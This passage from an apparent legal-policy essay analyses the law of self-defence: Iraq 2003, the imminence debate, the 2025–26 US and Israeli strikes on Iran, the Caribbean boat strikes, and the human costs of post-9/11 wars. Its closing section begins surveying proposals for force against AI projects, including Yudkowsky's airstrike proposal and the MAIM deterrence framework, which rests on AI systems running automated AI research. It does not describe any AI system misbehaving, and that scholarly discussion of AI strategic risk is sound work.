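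The strategy seemed to fit Iraq, which the United States and Britain accused of hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. But when they invaded in March 2003, their letters to the Security Council relied on earlier Council resolutions rather than on the strategy. Resolution 678 had authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. Resolution 687 had set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, including Iraqi disarmament. In November 2002 the Council had found in resolution 1441 that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations. The two governments argued that this breach revived the authority to use force under resolution 678.

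Many lawyers rejected the argument, partly because the Council had given Iraq a final opportunity to comply in resolution 1441 and had not authorised anyone to attack if it didn't. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* stresses that the United States based its legal case on the breach of the ceasefire resolution, not on preventive self-defence. The United States did add in its letter that the invasion was necessary to defend the country from the threat Iraq posed.

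The choice to rely on resolutions about Iraq suggests that neither Britain nor the United States had much confidence in the preventive claim. In confidential advice to the prime minister on 7 March 2003, the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, wrote that international law did not recognise the American doctrine of force against future dangers if it meant more than a proportionate response to an imminent attack. American motives are harder to establish, because Washington had other reasons to rely on the resolutions. It needed an argument that Britain could share, and this one gave other countries no general right to attack their enemies. Whatever the reason, the invasion is poor evidence of *opinio juris* for preventive self-defence, because the states that invaded did not claim that the law allowed it.

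### The High-level Panel's answer

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had meanwhile asked a panel of sixteen former ministers, diplomats and other senior figures to review how the UN dealt with threats. The High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change reported in December 2004. It accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if no other means would stop it and the response is proportionate. It said that a state that feared a more distant danger, such as a hostile government's attempt to build nuclear weapons, should take its evidence to the Security Council, which could authorise preventive force. The panel warned that to allow one state to act alone against such a danger was "to allow all", and it saw no need to rewrite Article 51.

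The Council may refuse to authorise force, perhaps because of a veto. The panel answered this objection by saying that if a threat is not imminent, there is by definition still time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, and for another request to use force. This answer is good when the danger grows slowly and in the open, but weaker when a government can finish a weapon in secret or move it underground. The last chance to stop the weapon may then come well before any attack is imminent.

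The panel's report did not settle the law. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement objected even to the part on imminent attacks, and at the UN summit in September 2005 world leaders declared only that the Charter's existing provisions were sufficient. The proposal is still a useful statement of the middle position. It goes further than governments that insist on an actual attack, but it leaves preventive action to the Security Council.

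### What counts as imminent

Governments that accepted the panel's line could still move it by redefining "imminent". In his influential principles of 2012, Daniel Bethlehem proposed that governments weigh the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of attacks, the likely harm, and whether they would have another chance to defend themselves with less damage to others. Under his principles, a government need not know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, but it must have a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent.

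Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser, endorsed these factors in a 2016 speech (Lawfare, *State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan's Speech at ASIL*). Britain and Australia adopted them in 2017.

Critics object that most of the factors have little to do with time. The scale of the possible harm does not bring an attack closer, and a government's best chance to bomb a factory may pass years before the factory's products could reach anyone. If those factors are given enough weight, "imminent" means little more than "serious". In Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton call the "last window of opportunity" version of imminence the most expansive reading of anticipatory self-defence, and associate it with Israel, Britain and Australia.

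Bethlehem's factors are easier to defend for attacks by armed groups, the danger he had in mind. A cell that has bombed before and is planning another attack may disappear into a city tomorrow, so the risk of losing the chance to stop it matters as much as the date of the attack. But that risk matters because somebody is already planning an attack. If nobody were planning one, the same factor would permit a strike on a mere capability, which the Security Council condemned in 1981.

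### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing nuclear and missile sites in Iran and killing people it linked to the nuclear programme. Its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, explained the operation in a letter attached to Danon (2025), *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. He called Iran's nuclear and missile programmes an "existential and imminent threat", and said that Iran had accelerated its secret work on a nuclear weapon and planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. He wrote that Israel had acted in the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

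That phrase concerns Iran's acquisition of a weapon, not its use. If the danger was that Iran would soon have a bomb, Israel's argument was preventive, even though Sa'ar used the language of imminence. He also argued that Israel was already in an armed conflict with Iran, because Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and was substantially involved in attacks by Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. If that is right, Israel was responding to past and continuing attacks. But according to the critique of the later US memorandum, both Iranian barrages followed Israeli attacks on Iranian or allied officials, including a strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus.

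The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and reported the strikes to the Council in *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025). It claimed collective self-defence of Israel, so its case depended largely on Israel's. The letter does not use the word "imminent". In it, the United States said it aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop the threat of Iran "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon", and argued that it would be dangerous to assume that Iran would not use such a weapon. This was much closer to Israel's defence of its 1981 strike on Osirak than to the American view of that strike.

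Iran replied, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), that Article 51 applies only if an armed attack occurs and that the American strikes were an act of aggression. At an emergency meeting on 13 June, several Council members had already condemned Israel's attack as a clear breach of the Charter, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). Governments that denounced it included Japan and Saudi Arabia as well as China and Russia, according to *Asian Leaders Condemn Israeli Strikes on Iran*, an article on an anti-war news site. The Council did not repeat its 1981 condemnation, but the United States was now a party to the fighting and could veto any resolution against it.

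### The argument from a continuing war

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, on a much larger scale, and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and neighbouring states. The United Nations (2026) reported that the United States and Iran reached a ceasefire on 8 April, although Israel continued its operations in Lebanon.

Israel's defence ministry called the opening attack "preemptive". In *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the United States instead described the operation as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" it had reported in June, and again claimed to be defending Israel as well as itself. It added that any judgement of how imminent the threat was must consider "decades" of hostile Iranian conduct, going back to the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran.

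Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, developed the argument in a statement of 21 April, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He said that years of attacks by Iran and its allies had created an armed conflict that the ceasefire of June 2025 only paused. He argued that a state already fighting in self-defence does not need to show a new armed attack, or a newly imminent one, before each operation. He quoted Egan, who had made this point about wars against armed groups, and held that it "applies equally" to war with another state.

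If the argument is right, the United States does not need preventive self-defence, because how early it may strike was settled when the conflict began. According to the critique of the memorandum, Rubinstein confuses two bodies of law. One protects soldiers and civilians once an armed conflict exists, and the capture of a single soldier may be enough to make it apply. The other governs whether a state may use force at all. For instance, Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

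The facts also fit poorly with Rubinstein's argument. President Donald Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June war, and in October 2025 the State Department had listed it among the wars Trump had ended, yet Rubinstein wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities. He named no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the June ceasefire and 28 February.

In Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, a specialist in the law of war defends the continuing-conflict argument. He argues that a ceasefire only suspends a conflict and that critics who examine each attack separately overlook a long campaign by Iran and its allies. He compares the dispute with the one after 2001, when lawyers eventually accepted self-defence against armed groups. But he says force must still be necessary and proportionate throughout a conflict, and concedes that the American case may be weakest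 on this requirement, because Washington's reasons were unclear and kept changing. Trump had said in 2025 that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the nuclear threat.

Necessity was also in doubt because Omani mediators had said that technical talks would continue the following week, although the United States claimed in its letter that peaceful measures had been exhausted. In 2018, the United States had also left the earlier agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme.

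### An argument for prevention in a footnote

Rubinstein stated that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" to justify the war. He still discussed at length how imminence should work for nuclear weapons, citing Bethlehem's principles. In a footnote he went further, arguing that the last effective chance to defend a population against Iran or another "rogue regime" would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it".

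This is in effect preventive self-defence, and it resembles the reasoning of the 2002 strategy. It also shows how ideas that lawyers developed for armed groups after 2001 can make early force against states easier to defend. Bethlehem wrote his factors for groups that attack repeatedly and in secret, and Rubinstein applied them to a government's weapons programme. Still, a government makes only a weak legal claim when it sets out a theory in a footnote and says that its case does not depend on imminence, and other states could reasonably leave that claim unanswered.

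### How states and the Council reacted

The Security Council's main response to the war, Resolution 2817, did not address the attack that started it. The resolution, adopted on 11 March by thirteen votes to none, demanded that Iran stop attacking Jordan and the Gulf states. China and Russia abstained because the text did not acknowledge the American and Israeli strikes, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). The Council affirmed the right of self-defence against Iran's "deplorable armed attacks" (Center for Israel Education, 2026). Bahrain led the drafting, and 135 other states co-sponsored the text. A rival Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire received four votes in favour and two against, with nine abstentions (The Online Citizen, *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan*, 2026).

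The Council's 2026 resolution did not mention the opening strikes, and it affirmed the right of self-defence of the states Iran had hit. In 2001, by contrast, the Council had affirmed self-defence in a resolution about the attacks on the United States. Members could condemn Iranian missiles falling on countries that had not attacked Iran without taking a position on the war's legality, and most of them evidently preferred to do so. The American veto also ruled out a condemnation of the opening strikes like the one in 1981. The resolution is therefore weak evidence that anyone accepted the American claim.

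Individual governments were divided. France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland opposed the operation, as did China and Russia. Britain at first refused to support the attacks, then let American aircraft use its bases for what it called "specific and limited defensive action" against Iranian missile sites. Canada supported the aim of stopping an Iranian bomb, but its prime minister, Mark Carney, later called the operation "inconsistent with international law". A joint statement by Britain, France and Germany condemned Iran's attacks and called for negotiations (Al-Monitor, 2026). Australia's prime minister came closest to endorsing prevention when he supported the United States for "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon", but he approved of the goal without offering a legal argument.

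Lawyers were much less divided. An expert cited in Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* found that the strikes breached the UN Charter and the rules on self-defence, and more than 100 US-based experts signed a letter denouncing the war as illegal. The Institute of International Law (2026), a long-established association of scholars and judges, declared on 31 March that preventive self-defence has no legal basis without an actual or "manifestly imminent" attack. It repeated its 2007 position that only the Security Council may authorise force against a mere threat.

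Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen saw a "momentous gap" between this consensus and the mild reaction of many governments. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, they suggested that the gap might signal a return to the older idea that a state may do whatever its self-preservation requires, or a readiness to treat some illegal wars as legitimate. They considered both possibilities highly problematic. Dannenbaum and Hamilton think instead that some allies reacted mildly because they feared the US president, and others because they liked the likely result. The mixed statements from Britain and Canada fit this explanation better than they fit a new legal belief. Carney said that no such right existed, so his statement could hardly have helped to create one.

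### Breaking a rule and changing it

In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan sees a more fundamental change in the US administration's "explicit abandonment of any pretense of legal compliance". He argues that even the contested doctrines after 2001 were attempts to interpret the law, whereas the attacks on Iran, like the raid on Venezuela in January, disregarded it.

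There is evidence for this. Trump has said that he does not need international law and that only his "own morality" limits him. According to an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, he and many of his officials seem to regard international law as irrelevant to American conduct. Rubinstein's statement came almost two months after the war began, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the State Department posted it online without sending it to the media.

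But the claim is too strong. Khachatryan's article does not mention the letter of 10 March, in which the United States invoked Article 51, named a state it was defending and claimed to have met the conditions of necessity and proportionality. Rubinstein then answered critics at length, with footnotes. These arguments may be bad, and the officials who ordered the strikes may not have cared about them, but the government still thought it worth presenting its war as lawful.

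In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice observed that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, the state confirms the rule instead of weakening it. A government that wants to change customary law has to claim a right that other states could also use, and then see whether they accept it. The United States claimed such a right in 2014 with the "unwilling or unable" test. But in March 2026 it called Iran "a uniquely dangerous actor", which gives other states no general rule to accept or reject.

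Dannenbaum and Hamilton similarly argue that the United States and Israel proposed no doctrine they would allow their enemies to use, and sought no approval from the Council or the General Assembly. Rubinstein's footnote, published six weeks later, comes closest to such a doctrine, because it would cover any avowedly hostile government close to building a nuclear weapon. Few of the states that tolerated the war would welcome a rule that let a hostile neighbour judge when they were too close to building one.

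When a state abandons a rule, the law stays the same, but other states may become less willing to obey it. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) warns that the strikes set precedents for other countries that want to use force. These precedents are political rather than legal, because states have not generally accepted a right of preventive self-defence. A government that copies the attack on Iran can still point to how few consequences the attackers faced.

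## What did the expansion cost?

Imitation is only one possible harm from a wider right of self-defence. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the wars that followed 9/11, but it is hard to attribute those deaths to the legal claims that accompanied the fighting. Governments fought several of these wars on other legal grounds, and would probably have fought some of the rest whatever their lawyers had advised. The effects of the claims are easier to see in, for example, how long US forces stayed in Syria.

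### Deaths, displacement and spending

The best-known estimates come from Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), by the project's researchers, estimates that violence had killed between 905,000 and 940,000 people by 2023. The estimate covers Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere, including the part of the Syrian war that involved Islamic State. It counts only direct deaths, from bombs, bullets or fire, and includes soldiers and militants. Just under half of the dead, at least 408,749 people, were civilians.

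Indirect deaths come from hunger, disease and the collapse of hospitals and livelihoods. Savell (2023), in *How Death Outlives War*, estimates them at 3.6 to 3.8 million, which brings the total to at least 4.5 million. The estimate assumes four indirect deaths for every direct one and is not a count of individual deaths, according to the university's explanation of the method, reprinted in Common Dreams' *Deaths in Post-9/11 War Zones Top 4.5 Million*. The Geneva Declaration Secretariat (2008) proposed this ratio as a reasonable average after finding that most well-documented recent conflicts had between three and fifteen times as many indirect deaths as direct ones. Applied to the same direct deaths, that range would give between 2.7 million and about 14 million indirect deaths, so the estimate is useful for its order of magnitude. Savell does not attribute the deaths to any one combatant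 or cause.

The wars also displaced more than 38 million people from eight countries, abroad or within their own borders, according to Costs of War's *Civilians Killed & Displaced*. The US government had spent or committed more than $8 trillion by 2021. That total includes about $2.2 trillion for the expected cost of caring for veterans until 2050, as well as money that the Biden administration had only requested when Brown University (2021) announced the figure. Costs of War still used the 2021 figure in 2026, although it leaves out the war with Iran.

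### How much of this follows from the legal claims?

Afghanistan and Syria are the only two of the eight countries where the United States began a long campaign by claiming self-defence against a group based there. It justified the invasion of Iraq mainly by citing Security Council resolutions. The Council authorised the 2011 intervention in Libya. In Yemen, the government the Houthis had driven from the capital invited the Saudi-led coalition to intervene. The Philippine government accepted American help against insurgents. Much of the displacement in Pakistan followed offensives by the Pakistani army.

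Even in Afghanistan, the self-defence claim of October 2001 covers only the start of the war. By the end of that year, the country had a new government that consented to foreign troops, and the UN Security Council had authorised an international force. The deaths of the next two decades followed from the decision to fight, but a narrower view of self-defence would not have made the later war illegal. Legal objections probably would not have stopped the United States in 2001 either, though they might have kept some of its allies out of the war.

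The link is strongest in Syria, where the United States had neither consent nor a Security Council mandate. The "unwilling or unable" test probably also helped widen the coalition, since Canada and Australia joined the strikes in Syria only after adopting it. The US-led coalition has acknowledged killing more than 1,400 civilians in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars, a monitoring group, estimates at least 8,000. Only the Syrian deaths in either figure can be linked to the expansion of self-defence, because Iraq had asked for help. Both figures are far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of deaths in Syria's civil war, most of which were unrelated to the American claim.

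### Russia, Turkey and Iran

Russia adopted the new arguments within a year of 9/11. Chechen separatists were sheltering in the Pankisi Gorge, a valley in northern Georgia. On 11 September 2002, President Vladimir Putin claimed a right under Article 51 to act against them there, and accused Georgia of neglecting its duties under resolution 1373. Russia added in a letter to the UN Secretary-General, quoted in the Lieber Institute article, that no operation would be needed "if the Georgian leadership actually controls its own territory".

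Aircraft had already bombed the gorge in August. Russia denied responsibility, but the White House blamed it and condemned the raid as a violation of Georgia's sovereignty. Georgia replied that it had cleared the gorge of fighters "in line with its obligations under resolution 1373", the same resolution Russia had cited against it. American instructors were training Georgian troops at the time, and according to the Lieber Institute article, this helped push Russia and Georgia into an agreement on border cooperation.

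Turkey had been sending troops into northern Iraq to fight the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group, since well before 2001, so American claims cannot explain why it crossed the border. They did affect how it justified doing so. In July 2015, after an Islamic State bomber killed more than 30 people in the Turkish town of Suruç, Turkey invoked Article 51 and told the Security Council that the Syrian government was neither able nor willing to prevent such attacks. It invoked Article 51 again when it invaded the Syrian district of Afrin in January 2018 and when it launched another offensive further east in October 2019.

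The target in 2018 and 2019 was the YPG, a Kurdish militia that Turkey regards as part of the PKK. The United States had relied on the YPG as its main partner on the ground against Islamic State, so Turkey was justifying attacks on a US partner with an argument that the United States itself had promoted. Syria called the operations aggression. In 2019 the Arab League condemned the offensive and the European members of the Security Council called on Turkey to stop, but the Council adopted nothing. Iraq has repeatedly protested about Turkish operations on its territory, and took a complaint to the Council in July 2022 after shelling killed nine people at a holiday resort. Turkey denied responsibility.

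Iran made a similar claim on 15 January 2024, when it fired missiles at Erbil, in northern Iraq, and killed at least four civilians. It said it had hit an Israeli spy base and was defending its own security. Iraqi officials denied that the base existed, and Iraq recalled its ambassador and accused Iran of aggression in a complaint to the Security Council.

The next day Iran struck Jaish al-Adl, a militant group based in Pakistan that had killed eleven Iranian police officers a month earlier. Iran's foreign minister said the strike had targeted only Iranian terrorists on Pakistani soil. Pakistan said it had killed two children, and on 18 January Pakistan bombed Baloch separatists inside Iran. Pakistan complained that the separatists had sanctuary in "ungoverned spaces" there and that Iran had failed to act on its warnings. This argument is close to the unwilling or unable test. Both governments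 soon sent their ambassadors back. India said it understood actions that countries take in self-defence.

Russia's claim is the best evidence that the response to 9/11 encouraged imitation, because Putin cited a resolution that the Security Council had adopted after the attacks and made the claim on their anniversary. The evidence is weaker for Turkey and Iran, which had both struck Kurdish groups in Iraq in the 1990s and so did not need an American precedent. However, it was harder for the United States to object to such strikes after 9/11, since it could no longer treat the host state's lack of consent as decisive.

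### The boat strikes and the raid on Caracas

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a small boat in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, killing everyone on board. It has since attacked more than 70 vessels there and in the eastern Pacific. The attacks had killed at least 246 people by 30 November 2026, according to DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026). The military has seldom offered evidence of what the boats were carrying.

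The Trump administration gave two legal grounds for the strikes. It described them as self-defence against "designated terrorist organizations", and in October 2025 it told Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict, which is one against an armed group rather than another state. The second ground matters because soldiers in an armed conflict may kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, which police may not do to suspected criminals.

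Both grounds draw on arguments US lawyers developed after 2001, namely that a non-state actor could commit an armed attack and that a country could be at war with a group scattered across several continents. In 2006 the US Supreme Court treated the fight against al-Qaeda as an armed conflict that was not between states. The administration applied the same category to cartels after labelling them terrorist organisations. It did not need the unwilling or unable test, because the boats were outside any country's territorial waters.

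But the older claims all began with a violent attack, and the cartels had not mounted one against the United States. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, writes that deaths from illicit drugs "are not assimilable to an armed attack under international law" (quoted in Common Dreams, *UN Expert Says Trump 'Murder' Spree at Sea*). Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the UN but do not speak for it. In *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea* (2026), Saul also rejects the claim that the law of armed conflict permits the killings, and calls them serial extrajudicial killings.

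He is right about self-defence. If selling a deadly product were an armed attack, a government could bomb smugglers whenever a drug had killed enough of its citizens. Necessity would also be hard to show, because the US Coast Guard had long stopped and searched drug boats, and CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* notes that the fentanyl behind many fatal overdoses usually arrives overland from Mexico.

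The boat strikes also had a weaker basis in domestic law. Within days of the 2001 attacks, Congress authorised force against those responsible. The Pentagon conceded in a report to Congress that it had no such authorisation for the boat strikes and relied on the president's own powers, according to JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026).

On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Homestead and Kavanagh (2026) report in *Budgetary Costs of U.S. Military Operations in Venezuela, the Caribbean* that about 75 people died, including 32 Cuban personnel and at least two civilians. They estimate that the raid and the boat campaign together had cost at least $4.7 billion by the end of March.

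The administration presented the raid largely as law enforcement, since Maduro was under indictment in the United States. Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, adds that it relied on a 1989 Justice Department memorandum, according to which the US constitution does not oblige the president to comply with the UN Charter. An argument about domestic law cannot justify the raid under international law, and this one predates 9/11 by twelve years. The raid therefore owes little to the doctrines that followed the attacks.

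Homestead and Kavanagh see a closer connection. They argue that classifying cartels, and what the administration called the drug-trafficking arm of Maduro's government, as terrorist organisations "paved the way" for the military build-up and eventually for the attack on Maduro. This is politically plausible, because Americans had heard for two decades that the military deals with terrorists. Legally, the label allows the US government to impose sanctions but gives it no right to invade.

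Several American allies criticised the raid at an emergency meeting of the Security Council, but nobody proposed a resolution, since the United States would have vetoed it. UN Watch's *China-Funded UN Expert Slams U.S. in Report to UNGA This Week* (2026), which is hostile to Saul, says he called the operation aggression in his 2026 report to the General Assembly. The boat strikes have continued. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, promised in September 2026 to seek the approval of allies in the region, but said the United States would "still blow up ships if need be".

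### Wars without an end point

A war of self-defence against a state usually ends with a ceasefire or a surrender, but an armed group may split, change its name or move to another country, which makes it much harder to decide when the threat is over. Article 51 says the right of self-defence lasts only until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, but a permanent member that is using force can veto any finding that it should stop.

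Islamic State lost its last Syrian territory in March 2019, but US troops stayed to secure what the US government called the group's "enduring defeat". In December 2024 the Pentagon disclosed that it had about 2,000 troops in the country, more than double the number it had been giving. US aircraft had also struck Syrian government forces, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and militias allied with them. Each new target needed its own justification, because the 2014 attacks on Iraq by other groups did not justify striking it.

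The White House report of 2016 allows a state to continue hostilities without reassessing its right of self-defence. The Lieber Institute article explains that this American reading of the law would let the United States stay in Syria until it had finished fighting Islamic State and al-Qaeda everywhere, even if Syria could already deal with them itself. Rubinstein made a similar argument about Iran in 2026.

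The article checks whether other states accept such a long right by surveying nine occasions on which a government relied on some version of the test, from the *Caroline* in 1837 to the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Three of these were American, including the 1998 strikes and the war of 2001. It finds that five of the other six support ending an intervention once the host state is again willing and able to act.

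| Intervention | How it ended | Supports ending once the host state can act? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain in the United States, 1837 | Britain withdrew and left enforcement to the American authorities | Yes |
| Israel in Lebanon, 1978 | The Council demanded withdrawal and sent a force to help restore Lebanese control | Yes |
| Turkey in Iraq, 1995–97 | Withdrawals followed Kurdish promises to restrain the PKK, then a ceasefire | Yes, on balance |
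| Israel against Lebanon and Syria, 1996 | International pressure produced a ceasefire | Neither way |
| Russia in Georgia, 2002 | The two governments agreed to cooperate on the border | Yes |
| Israel in Lebanon, 2006 | The Council called for a ceasefire and Lebanon promised to extend its authority | Yes |

The survey usefully corrects the American position, but it classifies some cases too generously. The Council's demand in 1978 shows what its members thought, but Israel invaded Lebanon again in 1982 and kept troops in the south until 2000. The survey also counts Afghanistan in 2001 as a use of the test, although the United States had accused the Taliban of supporting al-Qaeda. The article concedes that six cases without *opinio juris* can hardly establish a custom, but it finds even less support for a right that lasts until all hostilities end.

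More recent practice is less encouraging. In October 2025 Turkey's parliament renewed the authority to keep troops in Iraq and Syria for another three years, even though the PKK had announced in May that it would disband. Long deployments are among the harms easiest to trace to the wider claim of self-defence, because a government that accepted the limit in the Lieber Institute's survey would at least have to explain why the host state still could not act.

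### Resolution 1373 and national law

Resolution 1373 also required governments to pass counter-terrorism laws quickly, even though there was no agreed definition of terrorism. More than 140 had passed such laws by 2012, according to Human Rights Watch.

Andreopoulos (2019), in *The Resurgence of Hegemonic International Law*, criticises the Security Council for putting the enforcement provisions it wanted from the 1999 treaty on terrorist financing into resolution 1373 but omitting those on the rights of the accused and on human rights law. A state that dislikes part of a treaty can negotiate, attach a reservation or refuse to join, but it had none of these options with the resolution. He argues that many governments eagerly used the process to "launder" laws and police practices that would otherwise have been hard to defend.

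Successive UN special rapporteurs have reached similar conclusions. Martin Scheinin, the first to hold the post, warned in 2005 that the Council was calling for action against terrorism without defining it, which let governments apply the term to other conduct. In 2010 he recommended replacing resolution 1373 with one that did not rest on Chapter VII, because he thought that chapter's powers were meant for particular threats, not permanent rules.

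Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who held the post from 2017 to 2023, reported in 2019 that about two-thirds of the relevant letters the rapporteurs had sent to governments since 2005 concerned security measures used against civil society groups and activists. Some governments had prosecuted journalists and human rights defenders under vague laws on terrorism or extremism. Others had used rules on terrorist financing to restrict foreign donations or deny charities registration. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) reports that Saul recommended an updated, internationally recognised definition of terrorism in January 2026.

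Resolution 1373 explains why so many countries passed such laws at about the same time, but it explains less well how governments used them. Egypt had been under emergency law since 1981, and Britain had adopted a broad definition of terrorism in 2000. Some of the pressure on charities came from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In October 2001 it described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. A repressive government could have cracked down without the resolution, but the resolution gave it a binding international duty to cite when others complained. The Council did not begin telling states that their measures against terrorism must comply with human rights law until 2003, when many of the new laws were already in force.

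The missing definition of terrorism also matters for the boat strikes. In the report that UN Watch quotes, Saul argues that a criminal group mainly interested in profit is not terrorist, even if its violence intimidates a population. The Security Council has never adopted that limit, so resolution 1373 did not prevent the United States from calling a cartel a terrorist organisation.

### Who carries the burden?

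The law of self-defence gives every state the same right, but few can send aircraft into another country, and those that can are much less likely to be attacked this way. The unwilling or unable test adds to this inequality because it depends partly on the strength of a government's police and army. A poor country with a rebellion in a remote province may be "unable" for years. Andreopoulos calls resolution 1373 an example of "hegemonic international law", in which a dominant power makes rules for others without accepting the same restrictions.

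The counter-terrorism duties are formally equal too, but a small state with no terrorism problem had to write the same laws and monitor the same kinds of transactions as the United States, usually with far fewer officials. The permanent members can also protect themselves from censure. In March 2026, after the Council condemned Iran's missile attacks without mentioning the American and Israeli strikes that came first, Saul criticised it for condemning only Iran, according to The Express Tribune's *World in 'new dark age' of abuse* (2026).

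The division is partly between states that can retaliate and states that can't, not just between the West and everyone else. Iran and Pakistan are both developing countries, and both struck armed groups across their shared border. Pakistan could respond to Iran's strike because it had a modern air force. Georgia could not respond to Russia in the same way in 2002 and depended on American support, and Iraq could do little more than complain after the attack on Erbil.

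Weak states can also benefit from a wider right of self-defence. Armed groups do much of their damage in weak states, and Iraq asked for foreign help in 2014 because it could not defeat Islamic State alone. A strict rule would have protected Syria's sovereignty while leaving Iraq exposed to attacks from Syrian territory. The objection to a wider right is strongest where a powerful state acts only for itself, against a government that is trying to control the armed group and has asked for help.

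### What the defenders can claim

Defenders of a wider right point out that inaction also does harm. Al-Qaeda prepared the 9/11 attacks while the Taliban ignored the Security Council's demands to close the group's camps. Al-Qaeda has not carried out another attack on that scale since the United States drove it out of those camps.

The benefits are easier to connect to the legal claim in Syria. When Islamic State besieged the Kurdish town of Kobani in September 2014, more than 100,000 people fled to Turkey within days. American air strikes helped Kurdish fighters hold the town and drive the attackers out by January 2015. Iraq's consent could not have justified those strikes, because Kobani is in Syria. Islamic State later organised the Paris attacks partly from Syria, and its ability to direct such operations declined as it lost territory there. The Lieber Institute article, which opposes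 an open-ended American presence, accepts that there may have been convincing moral and political arguments for intervening in 2014 to protect civilians.

Nobody can reliably count the attacks that the wider use of force prevented. Governments keep much of the evidence secret, and they were improving intelligence, border controls and policing at the same time. In August 2006, for example, British police stopped a plot to blow up several transatlantic airliners by arresting the plotters, without any strike abroad. Military action can also create new enemies. Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which became powerful during the insurgency that followed the American invasion, though the legal case for that war did not rest on the wider right of self-defence. The record supports the use of force against al-Qaeda's bases in 2001 and Islamic State's territory after 2014 much better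 than it supports an indefinite campaign against every group that might one day attack.

The case for self-defence rests partly on a government's duty to protect its people. A neighbour's weakness is a poor reason for telling them to endure repeated attacks, and two judges of the International Court took a similar view in the Congo case. But Iran can make the same argument about Jaish al-Adl, and Pakistan about the Baloch separatists. Anyone who accepts it for the United States in Syria has to let those governments make it too, and then ask whether the force they used was necessary and proportionate.

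## Who has argued for force against AI programmes, and how have governments treated AI incidents?

Some writers on artificial intelligence think governments may one day want to sabotage or bomb an AI project because they fear what it will produce, even though the project, unlike al-Qaeda or Islamic State, has harmed nobody. These writers disagree about who should decide to use force and what it should achieve, and they say little about the law.

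### An airstrike to enforce a moratorium

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, called in *TIME* magazine for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the proposal and sets out two assumptions behind it, that governments can see how far other countries' AI projects have advanced and that an attack at the right point would keep anyone from building systems smarter than humans.

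Yudkowsky wanted the states enforcing the moratorium to obey it too, so they would not be bombing a competitor to get ahead. But the country in his example never joined the agreement, so it would not have broken a promise. He was proposing a policy, not describing a right that states already have.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that powerful states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could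 launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with AI systems that carry out AI research without human help. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of one such system, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. They call the process an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the likely route to superintelligence. A state with a modest lead could then leave its rivals far behind.

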